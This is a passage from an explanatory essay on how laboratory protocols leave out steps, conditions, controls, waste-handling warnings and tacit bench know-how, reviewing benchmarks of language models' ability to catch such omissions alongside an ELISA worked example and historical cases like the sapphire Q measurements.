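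Some of the lost credit may have been impossible to earn. If "500 µL of PBS" has become "an appropriate amount of buffer" and no other step gives the volume, a model that writes 500 µL is guessing. Under LabCompiler's own rules, a person would settle that question. But as the scoring scale is worded, a correction earns nothing if it leaves the defect unresolved, so a reviewer who writes "volume missing, ask whoever ran this last" would probably score zero despite handling the problem well. For omissions, the repair score therefore underrates a cautious reviewer and may reward a lucky guess.

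Language models do much better when they can choose from a list of possible answers. On 108 public multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting protocols from LAB-Bench, an earlier benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83% correctly and human respondents 79%. The 83% isn't comparable with the repair score of 39.0 because the two tests use different protocols and scoring. But the options in a multiple-choice question can include the missing content, so the model only has to recognise it.

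The deleted steps in the main test are also artificial, since a team chose them and removed them cleanly. For more natural errors, Li and colleagues collected 259 protocols written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition for students. Experts found an error in each protocol and wrote a correction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 43.6% of these errors on its own, LabCompiler 54.4%, and LabCompiler with its memory 76.8%. Their repair scores were 39.5, 45.8 and 55.5, respectively. These results average all four kinds of error, so they don't show how models handle the steps that students forget.

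The experts' choice of these protocols also favours visible mistakes. They kept a protocol only if it had one main defect that they could identify with confidence and correct in a defensible way. This excluded gaps they overlooked and gaps with several equally good remedies. If people do miss absent content, a test built from errors that people found will include too few omissions.

### Including protocols with nothing wrong

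*BioPRM* provides the comparison that the LabCompiler test lacks. Its test set has 2,649 short protocols, 1,345 sound and 1,304 with at least one error. The team trained a small language model to judge each step and the protocol as a whole, and tested other models on the same protocols. The table shows how often each of five of the models flagged faulty protocols (the detection rate) and how often it flagged sound ones.

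| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 79.6% | 9.4% |
| Claude-sonnet-5 | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6-luna | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 9.5% |
| Med-PRM (adapted) | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Med-PRM, a checker that other researchers had developed for medical reasoning, flagged almost every protocol, whether faulty or sound. It would look excellent in a test that included only faulty protocols. Claude-sonnet-5 and GPT-6-luna detected about three-quarters of the faulty protocols but also flagged nearly half of the sound ones. BioPRM had an advantage over them because its team trained it on the same kind of artificial errors and tuned its flagging threshold on similar protocols.

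The errors in the test fall into four types. Three of them, a wrong action, object or parameter, are errors of commission. The fourth is a wrong state, where a step relies on an object or condition that no earlier step has established or that is no longer available. This type is the closest to a missing step, but it also includes errors in protocols that may contain every step they need, such as using a sample that an earlier step discarded.

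BioPRM flagged 70% of all erroneous steps. For steps with an unmet precondition, it both flagged the step and named the right error type 49% of the time. Comparing these figures exaggerates how much harder unmet preconditions are, because only the second requires naming the type. F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, applies that requirement to all four types. Unmet preconditions were the hardest type, with an F1 of 60.0, about six points below wrong parameters at 66.1. Wrong objects scored 71.9 and wrong actions 84.6.

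Training may explain some of that gap. BioPRM was trained on about 4,900 steps with a wrong parameter but only 1,090 with an unmet precondition. Its second round of training paired each sound protocol with a faulty one that had the same number of steps and differed in one field of one step. This excluded protocols with a deleted step, and only 198 of the 10,586 pairs involved an unmet precondition. The method was therefore better suited to detecting wrong content, and a checker trained on more examples of missing steps might do better.

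Missing conditions hardly appear in these results because, under the labelling rules in *BioPRM*, an unspecified parameter isn't an error in itself. Neither is the omission of an optional detail or of a step outside the part of the experiment that the user asked about. The instructions to the other models repeat these rules and warn against assuming that an unmentioned intermediate detail didn't happen. This approach is meant to keep a checker from rejecting a legitimate protocol merely because it differs from a reference.

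The missing temperature in step 5 of the ovalbumin draft is acceptable under the *BioPRM* rules. It is probably a defect under the rules of Li and colleagues, who created vague instructions by removing a number, a unit or a range that the executor needs. The missing blocking step is harder to classify under the *BioPRM* rules. A reviewer might assume that the executor had blocked the plate without the protocol mentioning it, or might say that step 5 violates a prerequisite, which the instructions count as an error. Two teams could therefore apply their own rules correctly to the same draft and report different numbers of omissions.

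### When the executor is a robot

A person usually supplies some missing steps without noticing. For example, someone carrying a plate to a machine will open the lid if it is closed. A robot arm whose instructions omit that step will push the plate into the lid. Few protocols for people mention the lid, but they are complete given what the person following them already knows.

*PRISM*, from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a system in which a language model writes a plan in English and then translates it into robot commands. The commands run first in a simulation of the laboratory, which reports collisions, missing plates and movements beyond a robot's reach. Six models translated the same plan for PCR, a routine method of copying DNA. All except GPT-5 omitted the commands to open the plate reader and the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, before the robot arm inserted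 the plate.

This result complements the LabCompiler test because nobody had deleted these steps. A lack of detail in the request doesn't explain the omission well, since the models' instructions described each device's actions and special operating requirements. The researchers point out that most of the other robots in the laboratory don't need to be opened first, so the models may have followed the usual pattern where it didn't apply. But the researchers compared only each model's first attempt at one workflow, and all six models date from 2025.

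When the simulated arm hit a lid that the protocol had left closed, the software stopped the run and described the collision in English, and the model used that description to revise its commands. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the mistake at both devices and produced a valid protocol on the second run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected it only at the device mentioned in the message, so the arm hit the other closed lid and they needed a third run.

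Simulation catches a missing step only when the omission has a physical consequence that the simulation covers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also reached a version that passed every check but lacked the command to peel the seal off the plate before the reader measured it. The arm can carry a sealed plate to the reader without hitting anything, so the simulation reported success, but the measurement would have been wrong. The model added the step after a researcher noticed the problem and wrote an error message by hand. The missing blocking step in the ovalbumin draft is the same kind of omission, since a robot could pipette into an unblocked plate without any collision.

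Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less success when it reviewed its own work without the simulation. The researchers gave it a harder plan that sent two plates through the workflow and left both in the plate reader, which holds one. When they asked it to look for mistakes, it found the conflict over the reader and moved the first plate elsewhere. On a second review, it found and fixed a new problem, which was that the first plate was now in the way of the second. It then declared the protocol ready, although the commands to open the devices were still missing.

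That sequence looks like an example of the asymmetry, since the model caught a contradiction in the plan but overlooked an omission. It is only one case, though, and the final protocol still had plates turned the wrong way during transfers. That error is wrong content, so the model missed physical details of both kinds.

Longer procedures seem to produce more missing steps, although nobody has measured the effect precisely. *PRISM* also had models plan Cell Painting, a cell-staining method that requires many washes and additions in a fixed order. A single model working alone often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order as the plan grew. Four instances of a model with separate roles, including one that looked for missing information, produced a consistent plan. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a system that prepares experiments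 for a chemistry robot. The language model could lose track of its original instructions after a long conversation with the user, so the researchers added a separate check of the finished steps.

Missing conditions cause a different problem for robots. A person who reads "incubate for 1 hour" can start immediately, but several of the automated incubators in LabCompiler's catalogue need both a duration and a temperature. The control software in *PRISM* also rejects a command if a required field is empty. Trying to run the ovalbumin draft on these machines would reveal the missing temperature, whereas a technician might never notice it.

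But a required field ensures only that it contains a number. In the Cell Painting protocol, each model set "room temperature" to its own value between 22 and 25 °C. The control software accepts any of these, and for most purposes the choice probably doesn't matter. For a less familiar condition, a plausible guess could be wrong, and a reviewer who sees a complete set of numbers has little reason to ask where they came from.

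The models handled another missing number more openly. The plan called for storing a sealed plate at 4 °C indefinitely, but the incubator's documentation didn't cover indefinite storage. GPT-5 put the plate in the incubator for 24 hours and left a note telling the researcher to adjust the time. The other five models sealed the plate but didn't put it in the incubator, and left a note asking the researcher to arrange storage. GPT-5's approach is more convenient if 24 hours is suitable, but riskier if nobody reads the note.

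A system can also prompt the user for missing details before it writes a protocol. Panapitiya and colleagues designed AutoLabs to have the user confirm unclear details, such as the purity of a chemical or the concentration of a solution, and a person checks the steps before the robot runs. These prompts should work best for missing conditions, because the system can detect when the text mentions a solution without its concentration. It can prompt for a step that nobody has mentioned only if it already predicts that the step is needed.

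### Which gaps are harmless?

Much of this is arguably ordinary shorthand. Scientists leave out what their readers know, and a protocol that spelled out every lid and tube would be longer and harder to follow. The labelling rules in *BioPRM* are consistent with this view, and the false-alarm rates in the same work suggest why it matters. Readers soon stop paying attention to a reviewer who objects to half of all sound protocols. The false-alarm rate would be even higher if every unstated temperature counted as an error.

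The objection has some merit when people carry out the protocol. The laboratories that repeated published cancer experiments filled some of the gaps with their usual practice. This shows only that a competent laboratory can continue with an incomplete protocol. None of the tests described here involved observing technicians as they worked from an incomplete protocol, so there is no measurement of how often they notice a gap, fill it correctly, or fill it as a colleague would.

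LabCompiler sorts ambiguities by whether the work can continue. If an ambiguity prevents the system from building a usable set of instructions, the process stops. Otherwise, it continues with a note for a person. This rule is sensible for running a machine but a poor guide to harm. A closed lid stops the run at once and does little harm in a simulation, while an unblocked plate or an unpeeled seal lets the run finish and spoils the result.

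A more useful test is how many ways a competent executor could fill the gap, and whether they would all give the same result. A protocol can leave out how to open a lid because there is only one way to do it. A temperature between 22 and 25 °C leaves some choice, but the choice seldom affects the result. "An appropriate amount of buffer" could mean almost any amount, which matters more if the buffer sets a concentration than if it rinses a tube. The missing blocking step fails this test even for experienced people. Most of them would add it from habit, but they would choose different blocking proteins, times and temperatures, so their background readings might differ.

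Whether an omission matters can also change after someone has approved the protocol. Li and colleagues had experts divide 100 protocols into 643 tasks and, given the 45 devices available, assign each to a machine or a person. Machines got 376 tasks and people got 267. LabCompiler can reassign tasks when a laboratory acquires new equipment, so a task that a technician does this year may go to a robot next year. Shorthand that was harmless when the technician read it may then cause an error, because the text has not been updated for the robot.

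## Missing controls and missing waste handling

If someone corrected the substrate in the ovalbumin draft, added the blocking step and the missing temperature, and warned against drying, a technician or a robot could run the assay from start to finish and get a good standard curve. The protocol would still lack blank wells and instructions for handling the acid left in the plate.

Controls and waste disposal are easy to leave out of a protocol unnoticed because no other step depends on them. Tracing each step's preconditions can reveal a missing coating step, but it won't reveal a missing blank well, which no step needs as an input, or missing disposal instructions, because disposal comes last. The run can also finish normally without either. A missing control damages the conclusion, but the laboratory can often fix this by repeating the run with blanks. Missing disposal instructions endanger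 people who may never have seen the protocol, and repeating the run creates more waste.

### What each kind of control rules out

A control is useful because the experimenter knows in advance what it should show. A *negative control* lacks the thing being tested and should give no signal, while a *positive control* contains it and should give one. A *procedural control* goes through the same handling as the samples but without the material or treatment being tested, so any effect it shows comes from the handling. Many scientists would also call this a negative control.

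| Control | In the ovalbumin assay | Wrong conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | An extract of a similar food made without egg | "This food contains egg", when something else in the food produced the colour |
| Positive | The same egg-free extract with a known amount of ovalbumin added | "This food contains no egg", when the assay couldn't have detected it |
| Procedural | Extraction buffer taken through the whole extraction with no food in it | "The egg came from the food", when it came from a dirty blender |

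The blank wells missing from the draft are a simpler negative control. They contain no extract, so they can't detect colour caused by other ingredients in the food. The table uses an egg-free extract for this reason.

The draft's seven standards serve partly as a positive control, because they develop colour only if the antibodies and the enzyme work. But they contain ovalbumin in a clean solution, so they can't show whether something in a food extract keeps ovalbumin from binding to the antibody. Testing for that requires an extract with added ovalbumin.

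Positive controls matter most when the samples give a negative result. Qiu and colleagues used one in a drug test on retinal organoids, small pieces of retina-like tissue grown in the laboratory. Their system had suggested six drugs that might protect the organoids from a damaging chemical. The damage lowered the signal from ATP, a molecule that living cells use for energy. A compound already known to protect retinal tissue consistently raised that signal in three independent experiments, so the measurement could detect protection. Three of the six drugs showed no consistent improvement. Without the known compound, a reader couldn't tell whether those drugs or the measurement had failed. Researchers ran the drug tests, so this example doesn't show that a model would have proposed the control.

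### A reading that is almost all background

Suppose a food extract reads 0.45, and blank wells on the same plate would have read 0.40. Only 0.05 of the reading comes from ovalbumin, and the other 0.40 is background. An executor who runs no blanks sees only the 0.45, which looks like a modest but real amount of egg.

The standard curve may not prevent this mistake. Suppose the lowest standard contains 1 ng/mL of ovalbumin and reads 0.50. Background accounts for 0.40 of that, so each ng/mL adds 0.10. The extract contains 0.5 ng/mL, so its reading falls below the lowest standard's, and the executor has to decide how to extend the curve towards zero. Someone who assumes that no ovalbumin means no colour might draw a straight line from the lowest standard to the origin. The table compares the results, using illustrative numbers and assuming colour rises linearly with concentration.

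| Extract | Reading | Ovalbumin, with blanks | Ovalbumin, without blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No egg | 0.40 | 0 ng/mL | 0.8 ng/mL |
| A trace of egg | 0.45 | 0.5 ng/mL | 0.9 ng/mL |
| Plenty of egg | 1.80 | 14 ng/mL | 14 ng/mL |

The egg-free food appears to contain egg, in nearly the same amount as the food with a trace. At a reading of 1.80, the missing blanks make no difference because the standards on either side have the same background as the extract. The error affects only low readings, but these matter most to a laboratory that checks food sold as egg-free.

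One blank well would not be enough. If four blanks read between 0.36 and 0.44, an extract at 0.45 is barely outside their range, and the laboratory has little basis for claiming it found egg.

### When a missing control isn't an error

Laboratories sometimes rely on control readings from an earlier run, but the background can change between runs if, for example, incubation is shorter or washing is better. Suppose an extract reads 0.45 on a plate with no blanks, and last week's blanks read 0.40. Subtracting the old blanks gives a signal of 0.05. If today's background is really 0.25, the signal is 0.20, which is four times as large. Every plate therefore needs its own blanks, and a protocol that relies on old ones has an omission.

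Some controls test things that don't change from week to week. If someone showed last week that the detection antibody doesn't bind the other proteins in egg white, that result still holds for antibody from the same batch. A protocol can leave out that test, provided it records where to find the result.

In the organoid experiments, follow-up tests of three drugs shared one set of controls, which saves tissue and is sound if the experiments run side by side. In the first round of screening, some comparisons for two of the drugs were between different batches of organoids. Qiu and colleagues note that retinal organoids vary substantially between cultures, so a difference between batches might have nothing to do with the drug. They describe that round only as a preliminary screen and repeated the tests on both drugs.

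Protocols can also include customary controls that are uninformative in a particular assay. Some ELISAs include wells without the detection antibody. In the ovalbumin assay, only that antibody carries an enzyme, so these wells would show just the colour of the plate and the substrate. If the blanks read 0.05, the plate and substrate together can't account for much more than that, so the extra wells add nothing. The wells would help to explain a blank reading of 0.40.

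Leaving out a control isn't an error if no possible result from it would change the conclusion, even if a reference protocol includes it. Controls also take up space. On a 96-well plate, seven standards in duplicate fill 14 wells and leave room for 41 extracts in duplicate, and each additional control in duplicate displaces one extract. A model that proposes every conceivable control may therefore be no more useful to the user than one that misses a minor control. GPT-6 Astra failed one of the cloning tasks by proposing too many constructs.

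### Do models propose the controls an experiment needs?

Kwong, Magnano and colleagues (2026), in *Designing life science assessments in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT with first-year doctoral students at Harvard Medical School on take-home questions about experimental design. They tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The students had written their answers in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Three experienced graders marked all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

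The long questions asked for an experimental method, its main steps, and positive and negative controls with reasons. ChatGPT averaged 68% and the students 91%, although these figures are 66% and 87% in the paper's discussion section. The pass mark was 80%. ChatGPT chose methods and explained the steps about as well as the students, but did significantly worse on the parts that involved controls.

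One question involved DNA footprinting, in which an enzyme cuts DNA except where a protein covers it. The protected stretch appears as a gap in the pattern of fragments. A good answer would include a sample with no protein and explain that it shows whether the enzyme cut the DNA finely enough for a gap to indicate bound protein. ChatGPT often listed suitable comparisons, including one with no protein, without labeling them as positive or negative controls or explaining why they were needed. The low marks therefore partly reflect unexplained controls and don't measure how often controls were missing. Someone following such an answer would still have run the no-protein sample, but might not have known how to interpret it.

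Kwong and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to rewrite its answers with more detail about controls. Its average rose to 72%, against 84% for a new random selection of students, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). This is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. ChatGPT's average rose by only four points, and the other seven points of the 11-point narrowing came from a lower student average. The second comparison also covered one course module instead of two and used half as many answers, so any difference was harder to detect.

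The exam also told the model to provide controls, whereas a person who requests an ELISA protocol may not mention them. The most direct recent evidence on whether models include controls without being asked is still the cloning task, in which every design lacked the same control. But a single task can't show how often models leave controls out of ordinary protocols.

Larger benchmarks don't provide that rate either. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model, passed 30.7% of LifeSciBench's design and optimisation tasks, compared with 36.1% of all tasks. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the rubric's points, so it could pass without an important control or fail despite including every control.

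The rules for writing those rubrics make unprompted controls particularly hard to measure. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, reports that reviewers checked that each rubric contained only requirements the question had asked for. This is fair to the models, but if a question doesn't ask for controls, the rubric may have no way to reward an answer that includes them. The rule probably leaves some room for judgement. OpenAI's announcement says that an answer may be incomplete if it leaves out an important biological point, even one the question didn't raise, and a request for a complete experimental design could reasonably be read as asking for controls.

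BenchBench-Protocol comes closer, because 38 of its 149 tasks are mainly "plan audits", in which the model evaluates a plan and identifies anything missing, out of order or unsupported. But the benchmark does not score controls separately, and a missing control counts only if a rubric mentions it. Sivakumar and colleagues drew the rubrics from scientists' changes to protocols, so a rubric would be less likely to mention a control that the original and changed protocols both included or both left out.

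*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) asked models to build laboratory protocols from a fixed set of actions. In one example, o4-mini greatly simplified a plan for a lung-cancer study and departed from "several core principles of experimental design". The benchmark has two scores, one for how closely the sequence of steps matches a reference and one for whether the parameters are right. Like SCORE, it compares protocols with a reference, so it can't reward a control that the reference lacks.

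A better test would ask for ordinary protocols without mentioning controls. Experts would decide beforehand which wrong conclusions each experiment needs to rule out, then check whether the protocol rules them out. They would also need to penalize unnecessary controls, since otherwise the protocol with the longest list of controls would score best.

### What the executor needs to know about waste

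Whoever empties the ovalbumin plate after the last reading needs four pieces of information, which a laboratory usually keeps in different places.

| What they need to know | For the ovalbumin plate | Where the information usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which container to use | A labelled bottle for acid waste, in many laboratories | Local waste rules |
| What must not go into the same container | Bleach, because acid makes it release toxic chlorine gas | The reagents' safety data sheets |
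| Whether to neutralise the acid, and with how much | At least 0.26 g of sodium bicarbonate for 0.16 M acid, or 3.2 g for 2 M | Local rules for whether to do it, the protocol for the amount of acid |
| Who collects the container | The safety office or a contractor | Local waste rules |

The bicarbonate figures are for 96 wells with 100 µL of stop solution each. "Neutralise before disposal" is an incomplete instruction because the amount of bicarbonate needed depends on which supplier's stop solution the laboratory bought. The reaction also produces carbon dioxide, so the container has to stay open until the fizzing stops.

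Bleach is a realistic problem because many laboratories use it to disinfect biological waste. Someone who adapts the assay to measure a protein in blood may pour the contents of the finished plate into a bottle that already contains bleach, as the laboratory's rule for blood samples requires. The rules for blood and acid each make sense separately, but they conflict here because the plate contains both. A safety data sheet describes a chemical as the supplier sells it. The protocol combines the chemicals, so it is the natural place to warn about the combination.

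### Can a protocol leave waste to the safety documents?

Laboratories normally have other documents that cover most of these points. Suppliers provide safety data sheets that list a chemical's hazards, the substances to keep it away from, and advice on disposal. The institution adds its own rules for storage, protective equipment, spills and waste collection. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of automated research, states that every legitimate experimental research organisation has at least one safety officer, that every laboratory researcher receives safety training, and that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets mandatory rules in the United States.

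This arrangement is a good reason to leave waste handling out of a protocol. Journal authors and language models lack information about local rules, such as whether a particular building allows neutralised acid down the sink. A confident instruction that breaks those rules replaces an omission with an error of commission. Copying waste rules into every protocol also creates dozens of versions that nobody updates when the rules change. By this reasoning, the ovalbumin draft doesn't need a disposal step, because anyone with permission to run it already knows what to do with the plate.

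But that assumes the person running the protocol is trained and can connect it to the right local rule. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes ChemCrow, a language model connected to chemistry software. The paper notes that laboratories worldwide restrict access to people with proper training, but warns that following a model's recommendations may still cause accidents. A new student may have completed the safety course without realising that "stop solution" means sulfuric acid. A supervisor handing over the protocol in person would probably mention this, but a student who gets the protocol from a chatbot may not be told.

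*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details. More than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at three out of five or higher.

The same work tested whether 19 models recognise laboratory hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reported that it was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. GPT-4o, the best model on the text-only multiple-choice questions, answered 86.55% correctly. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none reached 70%. The two tests contain different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder listing is, but it fits the troubleshooting results, where models did much better when they could choose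 from possible answers.

Scores for listing hazards also varied by type, averaging 70.3% for the most common hazards but only 52.9% for problems arising from improper operation, which is probably closer to the mistake of pouring acid into bleach. Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to overemphasise some apparently severe hazards and neglect other relevant ones. A protocol with the same fault might warn prominently about acid burns but not mention bleach.

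GPT-4o-mini had the highest average score for listing hazards, at 67.85%, partly because it wrote longer lists, which had more chances to match the expected answers. When every model had to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini did better. Long lists are also a poor solution for novices, who need to know which warnings apply to the plate they are handling.

Extra safety material didn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues found that agents such as ChemCrow improved scores inconsistently, and that letting models look up reference documents often lowered them. Additional training, however, substantially improved smaller models. ChemCrow checks safety information before proceeding and stops if it classifies the reaction as dangerous. A routine ELISA protocol would presumably pass that check even if it lacked disposal instructions.

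All these scores come from models released in early 2025 or before, so newer models may well exceed 70%. The benchmark *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests hazard recognition and safe decisions from the viewpoint of the person or machine operating the equipment. It describes laboratory hazards as frequent and often hard to see, with usually irreversible consequences. But recognising a hazard in a test is easier than remembering to mention waste in a protocol without a prompt, and neither benchmark reports a score for remembering to do so.

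Staff at a remote facility that runs experiments for outside customers are trained and know their own waste rules, but they didn't design the experiment and may not know what the finished plate contains. Automation can determine where the waste goes, but staff may still not know what is in it. The robotic platform that Qiu and colleagues built, for example, has its own waste collection, so a protocol for it may not need to name a container. But if a shared container receives liquid from several experiments, acid and bleach could mix in it.

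It makes most sense for the protocol to describe the waste and for local documents to cover its container, treatment and collection. For the ovalbumin assay, one sentence would be enough: "The finished plate contains about 19 mL of substrate and dilute sulfuric acid, which must not be mixed with bleach; follow local rules for acid waste." The author can write this without knowing anything about the building. Staff at a remote facility can use it to choose the right container, and a new student who doesn't know the local rules will know to ask about them.

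## Bench know-how that nobody wrote down

Finally, the ovalbumin draft doesn't warn against letting the wells dry out before adding the substrate. Technicians who keep the wells wet out of habit have no reason to write that warning down, so neither colleagues nor language models can learn it from their protocols.

### Unsaid, practised and shared knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann (2025) quote Polanyi in *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* because their field, the large-scale study of proteins, relies on skills that people learn by practice and rarely document.

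Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulae or diagrams. Of this knowledge, a better protocol would add only what scientists can express but have not.

Collins, a sociologist of science, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Some of it merely goes unsaid. Some is physical skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. The rest belongs to a community, and newcomers learn it by taking part, as children learn how close to stand to a stranger.

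Knowledge can go unsaid because a laboratory wants to keep its tricks to itself or a journal doesn't have room for them. In what Collins calls mismatched salience, an expert and a newcomer pay attention to different variables, so the expert doesn't realise what needs explaining and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. An expert may also do something important without recognising that it matters, and a visitor can pick up the habit without either of them noticing.

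The table applies the three groups to the drying wells.

| What the executor needs | Kind of knowledge | Can a protocol supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| To have the substrate ready before the final wash | Unsaid | Yes, in one sentence |
| To know how long the wells can stand empty | Unsaid, and perhaps unknown | Yes, once someone has tested it |
| To tap out the liquid without overdoing it | Mostly bodily skill | Partly, but a demonstration is quicker |
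| To fill 96 wells quickly and evenly | Bodily skill | No, though better equipment reduces the skill needed |
| To know how soon "immediately" is | Shared by a community | Partly, by giving a time limit |

A laboratory could use a single plate to find out how long the wells can stand empty. Someone would put the same ovalbumin standard in several strips of wells, leave the strips empty for different times after the last wash, give each the same time with the substrate, and compare the colour. Few people would bother unless they already suspected drying was a problem.

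Filling the wells takes practice, and the time required depends on the equipment. At five seconds per addition, a person with a single-channel pipette needs eight minutes to fill 96 wells, so the last well stands empty about eight minutes longer than the first. An eight-channel pipette cuts this to one minute. An instruction to finish within two minutes would be easy to follow with the eight-channel pipette but impossible with the single-channel one.

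People learn what "immediately" means from their colleagues, although the word looks precise. In most laboratories it would leave time to pick up a pipette but not to answer the phone, which a new student may not know.

Two extra sentences would deal with most of the risk: "Put the TMB in a reservoir before the last wash. Tap the plate twice on absorbent paper, then fill every well within two minutes, using an eight-channel pipette." The numbers are illustrative, but the sentences show that most of this know-how can be written down. Practice would still make the additions more even.

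### A year spent looking for a stirring speed

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014) describes a breast tissue collaboration between Mina Bissell's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a group in Boston. Both groups broke tissue down into single cells and sorted the cells by type, using a machine that reads fluorescent labels. They used the same tissues and protocols but couldn't get similar data. After a year of going through every part of the process, they traced the difference to how fast each laboratory stirred the tissue while breaking it down.

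The stirring speed that caused the problem was easy to describe, since a protocol can give it as a number or at least name the stirrer and its setting. The hard part was realising that the speed mattered. David Crotty, who wrote the account, suggests that the search took so long because breaking up tissue is one of the most basic parts of the method, and the more complex parts were more obvious places to look.

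In the comments below the article, a reader involved in a project to replicate cancer studies argued that a third party could have found the difference at once by comparing the two laboratories' protocols. Another reader replied that the laboratories had already compared their written protocols, and found the difference only when they did the experiment side by side. If that is right, a reviewer would have had little chance of finding it, even with both protocols.

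Crotty also tells of several laboratories that shared a tissue-culture technique but couldn't reproduce one another's findings. After nearly a year, they found that collagen from the same supplier varied enough between batches to change the results. Two other laboratories moved to new universities and traced their failures to small differences in the local water. In other laboratories, a fan shook the incubator, so cells near the top grew differently from those at the bottom. These are second-hand stories about unnamed laboratories, but they show that some unwritten details, like the local water, are conditions nobody knew mattered rather than skills.

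Bissell argues that some cell lines are so sensitive that a newcomer may change the result without noticing. Gelman (2013), in *Replication backlash*, responds that authors should record as much as they can about the cells' surroundings. This would help with collagen batches, which have numbers printed on them. It would help less with the fan, because an author could record hundreds of facts about a room and still omit its vibrations. Collins argues more generally that a new and difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter. A protocol that tried to list them all would be unusable, and its author would still have to guess which ones to include.

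Gelman also argues that if a finding takes a year to reproduce, researchers should learn this from the article. Reporting the difficulty is easier than explaining it, because the original laboratory knows how much trouble it had even when it doesn't know why.

Explaining every failed replication by missing know-how can protect a false result indefinitely. The reader from the replication project called the appeal to "good hands" a terrible argument and pointed out that if a marker on a cell is real, several methods should detect it. Crotty answered that a failed repeat can't by itself distinguish a false result from a missed detail. Both points seem right. The breast-tissue groups could settle the matter only because they kept working together until their results agreed.

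### Silk thread and pork fat

Collins's study of sapphire covers a skill that was harder to pass on. Physicists wanted sapphire mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, and they needed to know sapphire's quality factor (Q), which measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. For about 20 years, nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 50 million.

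To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate with an electric field, and uses a laser to track how quickly the vibrations fade. Friction in the thread or the clamp makes them fade sooner. Mistakes therefore tend to make the measured Q too low, so a low reading in another laboratory didn't show that the Moscow values were wrong.

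A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value. The Glasgow team then tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks and measured no more than about 20 million. When they reported this, the physicist checked his notebooks and found that the crystal he had left with them was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week of work they measured more than 100 million. A crystal grown in the United States gave a similar result, which ruled out the suspicion that only Russian crystals could give such high values.

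Some of what the Glasgow team learned during these visits was already in print.

| Part of the method | What a reader could find in print | What the visits added |
|---|---|---|
| Grease | A fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal | How to apply the right amount |
| Length of the suspension | A diagram with a very short thread | That the diagram was literal, and that a short thread wastes fewer attempts |
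| Clamp | The principle of gripping the thread properly | How many tiny adjustments to make before giving up |
| Vacuum in trial runs | Probably nothing | That a poorer vacuum is good enough and halves the pumping time |

The grease is the clearest example. A reviewer checking the Moscow group's book for completeness would have found grease mentioned, with an explanation of where to put it. The Glasgow team had been using a commercial vacuum grease instead of animal fat, and switched to lard after watching their visitor. The visitor would grease a thick thread, wipe most of the lard off, and hang the crystal from it so that it left a faint ring. He then rehung the crystal from a finer thread, which sat in the ring. Alternatively, he greased the fine thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team copied this and found that some people's skin worked better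 than others', so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

One of the Glasgow physicists told Collins that he could judge the band of grease by eye but couldn't say exactly how much was enough. This is close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge, although a photograph of a good band beside a poor one might have helped. Other lessons were much easier to write down, such as "use a thread as short as possible" and "don't wait for the best vacuum until the final run."

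The team thought the most important lesson was patience. They had been inclined to accept a value after several runs gave the same answer, whereas their visitor would keep making tiny changes for days. The visits also convinced them that the Moscow results were real, which gave them a reason to continue after months of failure. We therefore can't tell from Collins's account how much of the effect came from better technique and how much from greater persistence. An Australian group briefly reported repeating the result independently in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so a visit was not the only way to succeed.

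Collins recommends that authors say how difficult an experiment was. They could report how many months and attempts the first success took, and how many attempts a new sample takes now. A laboratory could do the same for an ELISA by noting that its first four plates had patchy colour and that about one in 20 still does. This would keep a reader from abandoning the method after one bad plate, though it wouldn't tell them how to avoid the patches.

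A model that writes a protocol has never carried it out, so it has no results of its own to report. The protocol can include a laboratory's record of attempts if the source has one, and it can describe a step as difficult in general terms. If it gives a success rate without a source, the model probably invented the number.

### What tests of models show

Several recent tests measure whether models can help with problems that depend on bench experience. None of them isolates tacit knowledge, and a test on a computer can cover only the part of it that people can put into words.

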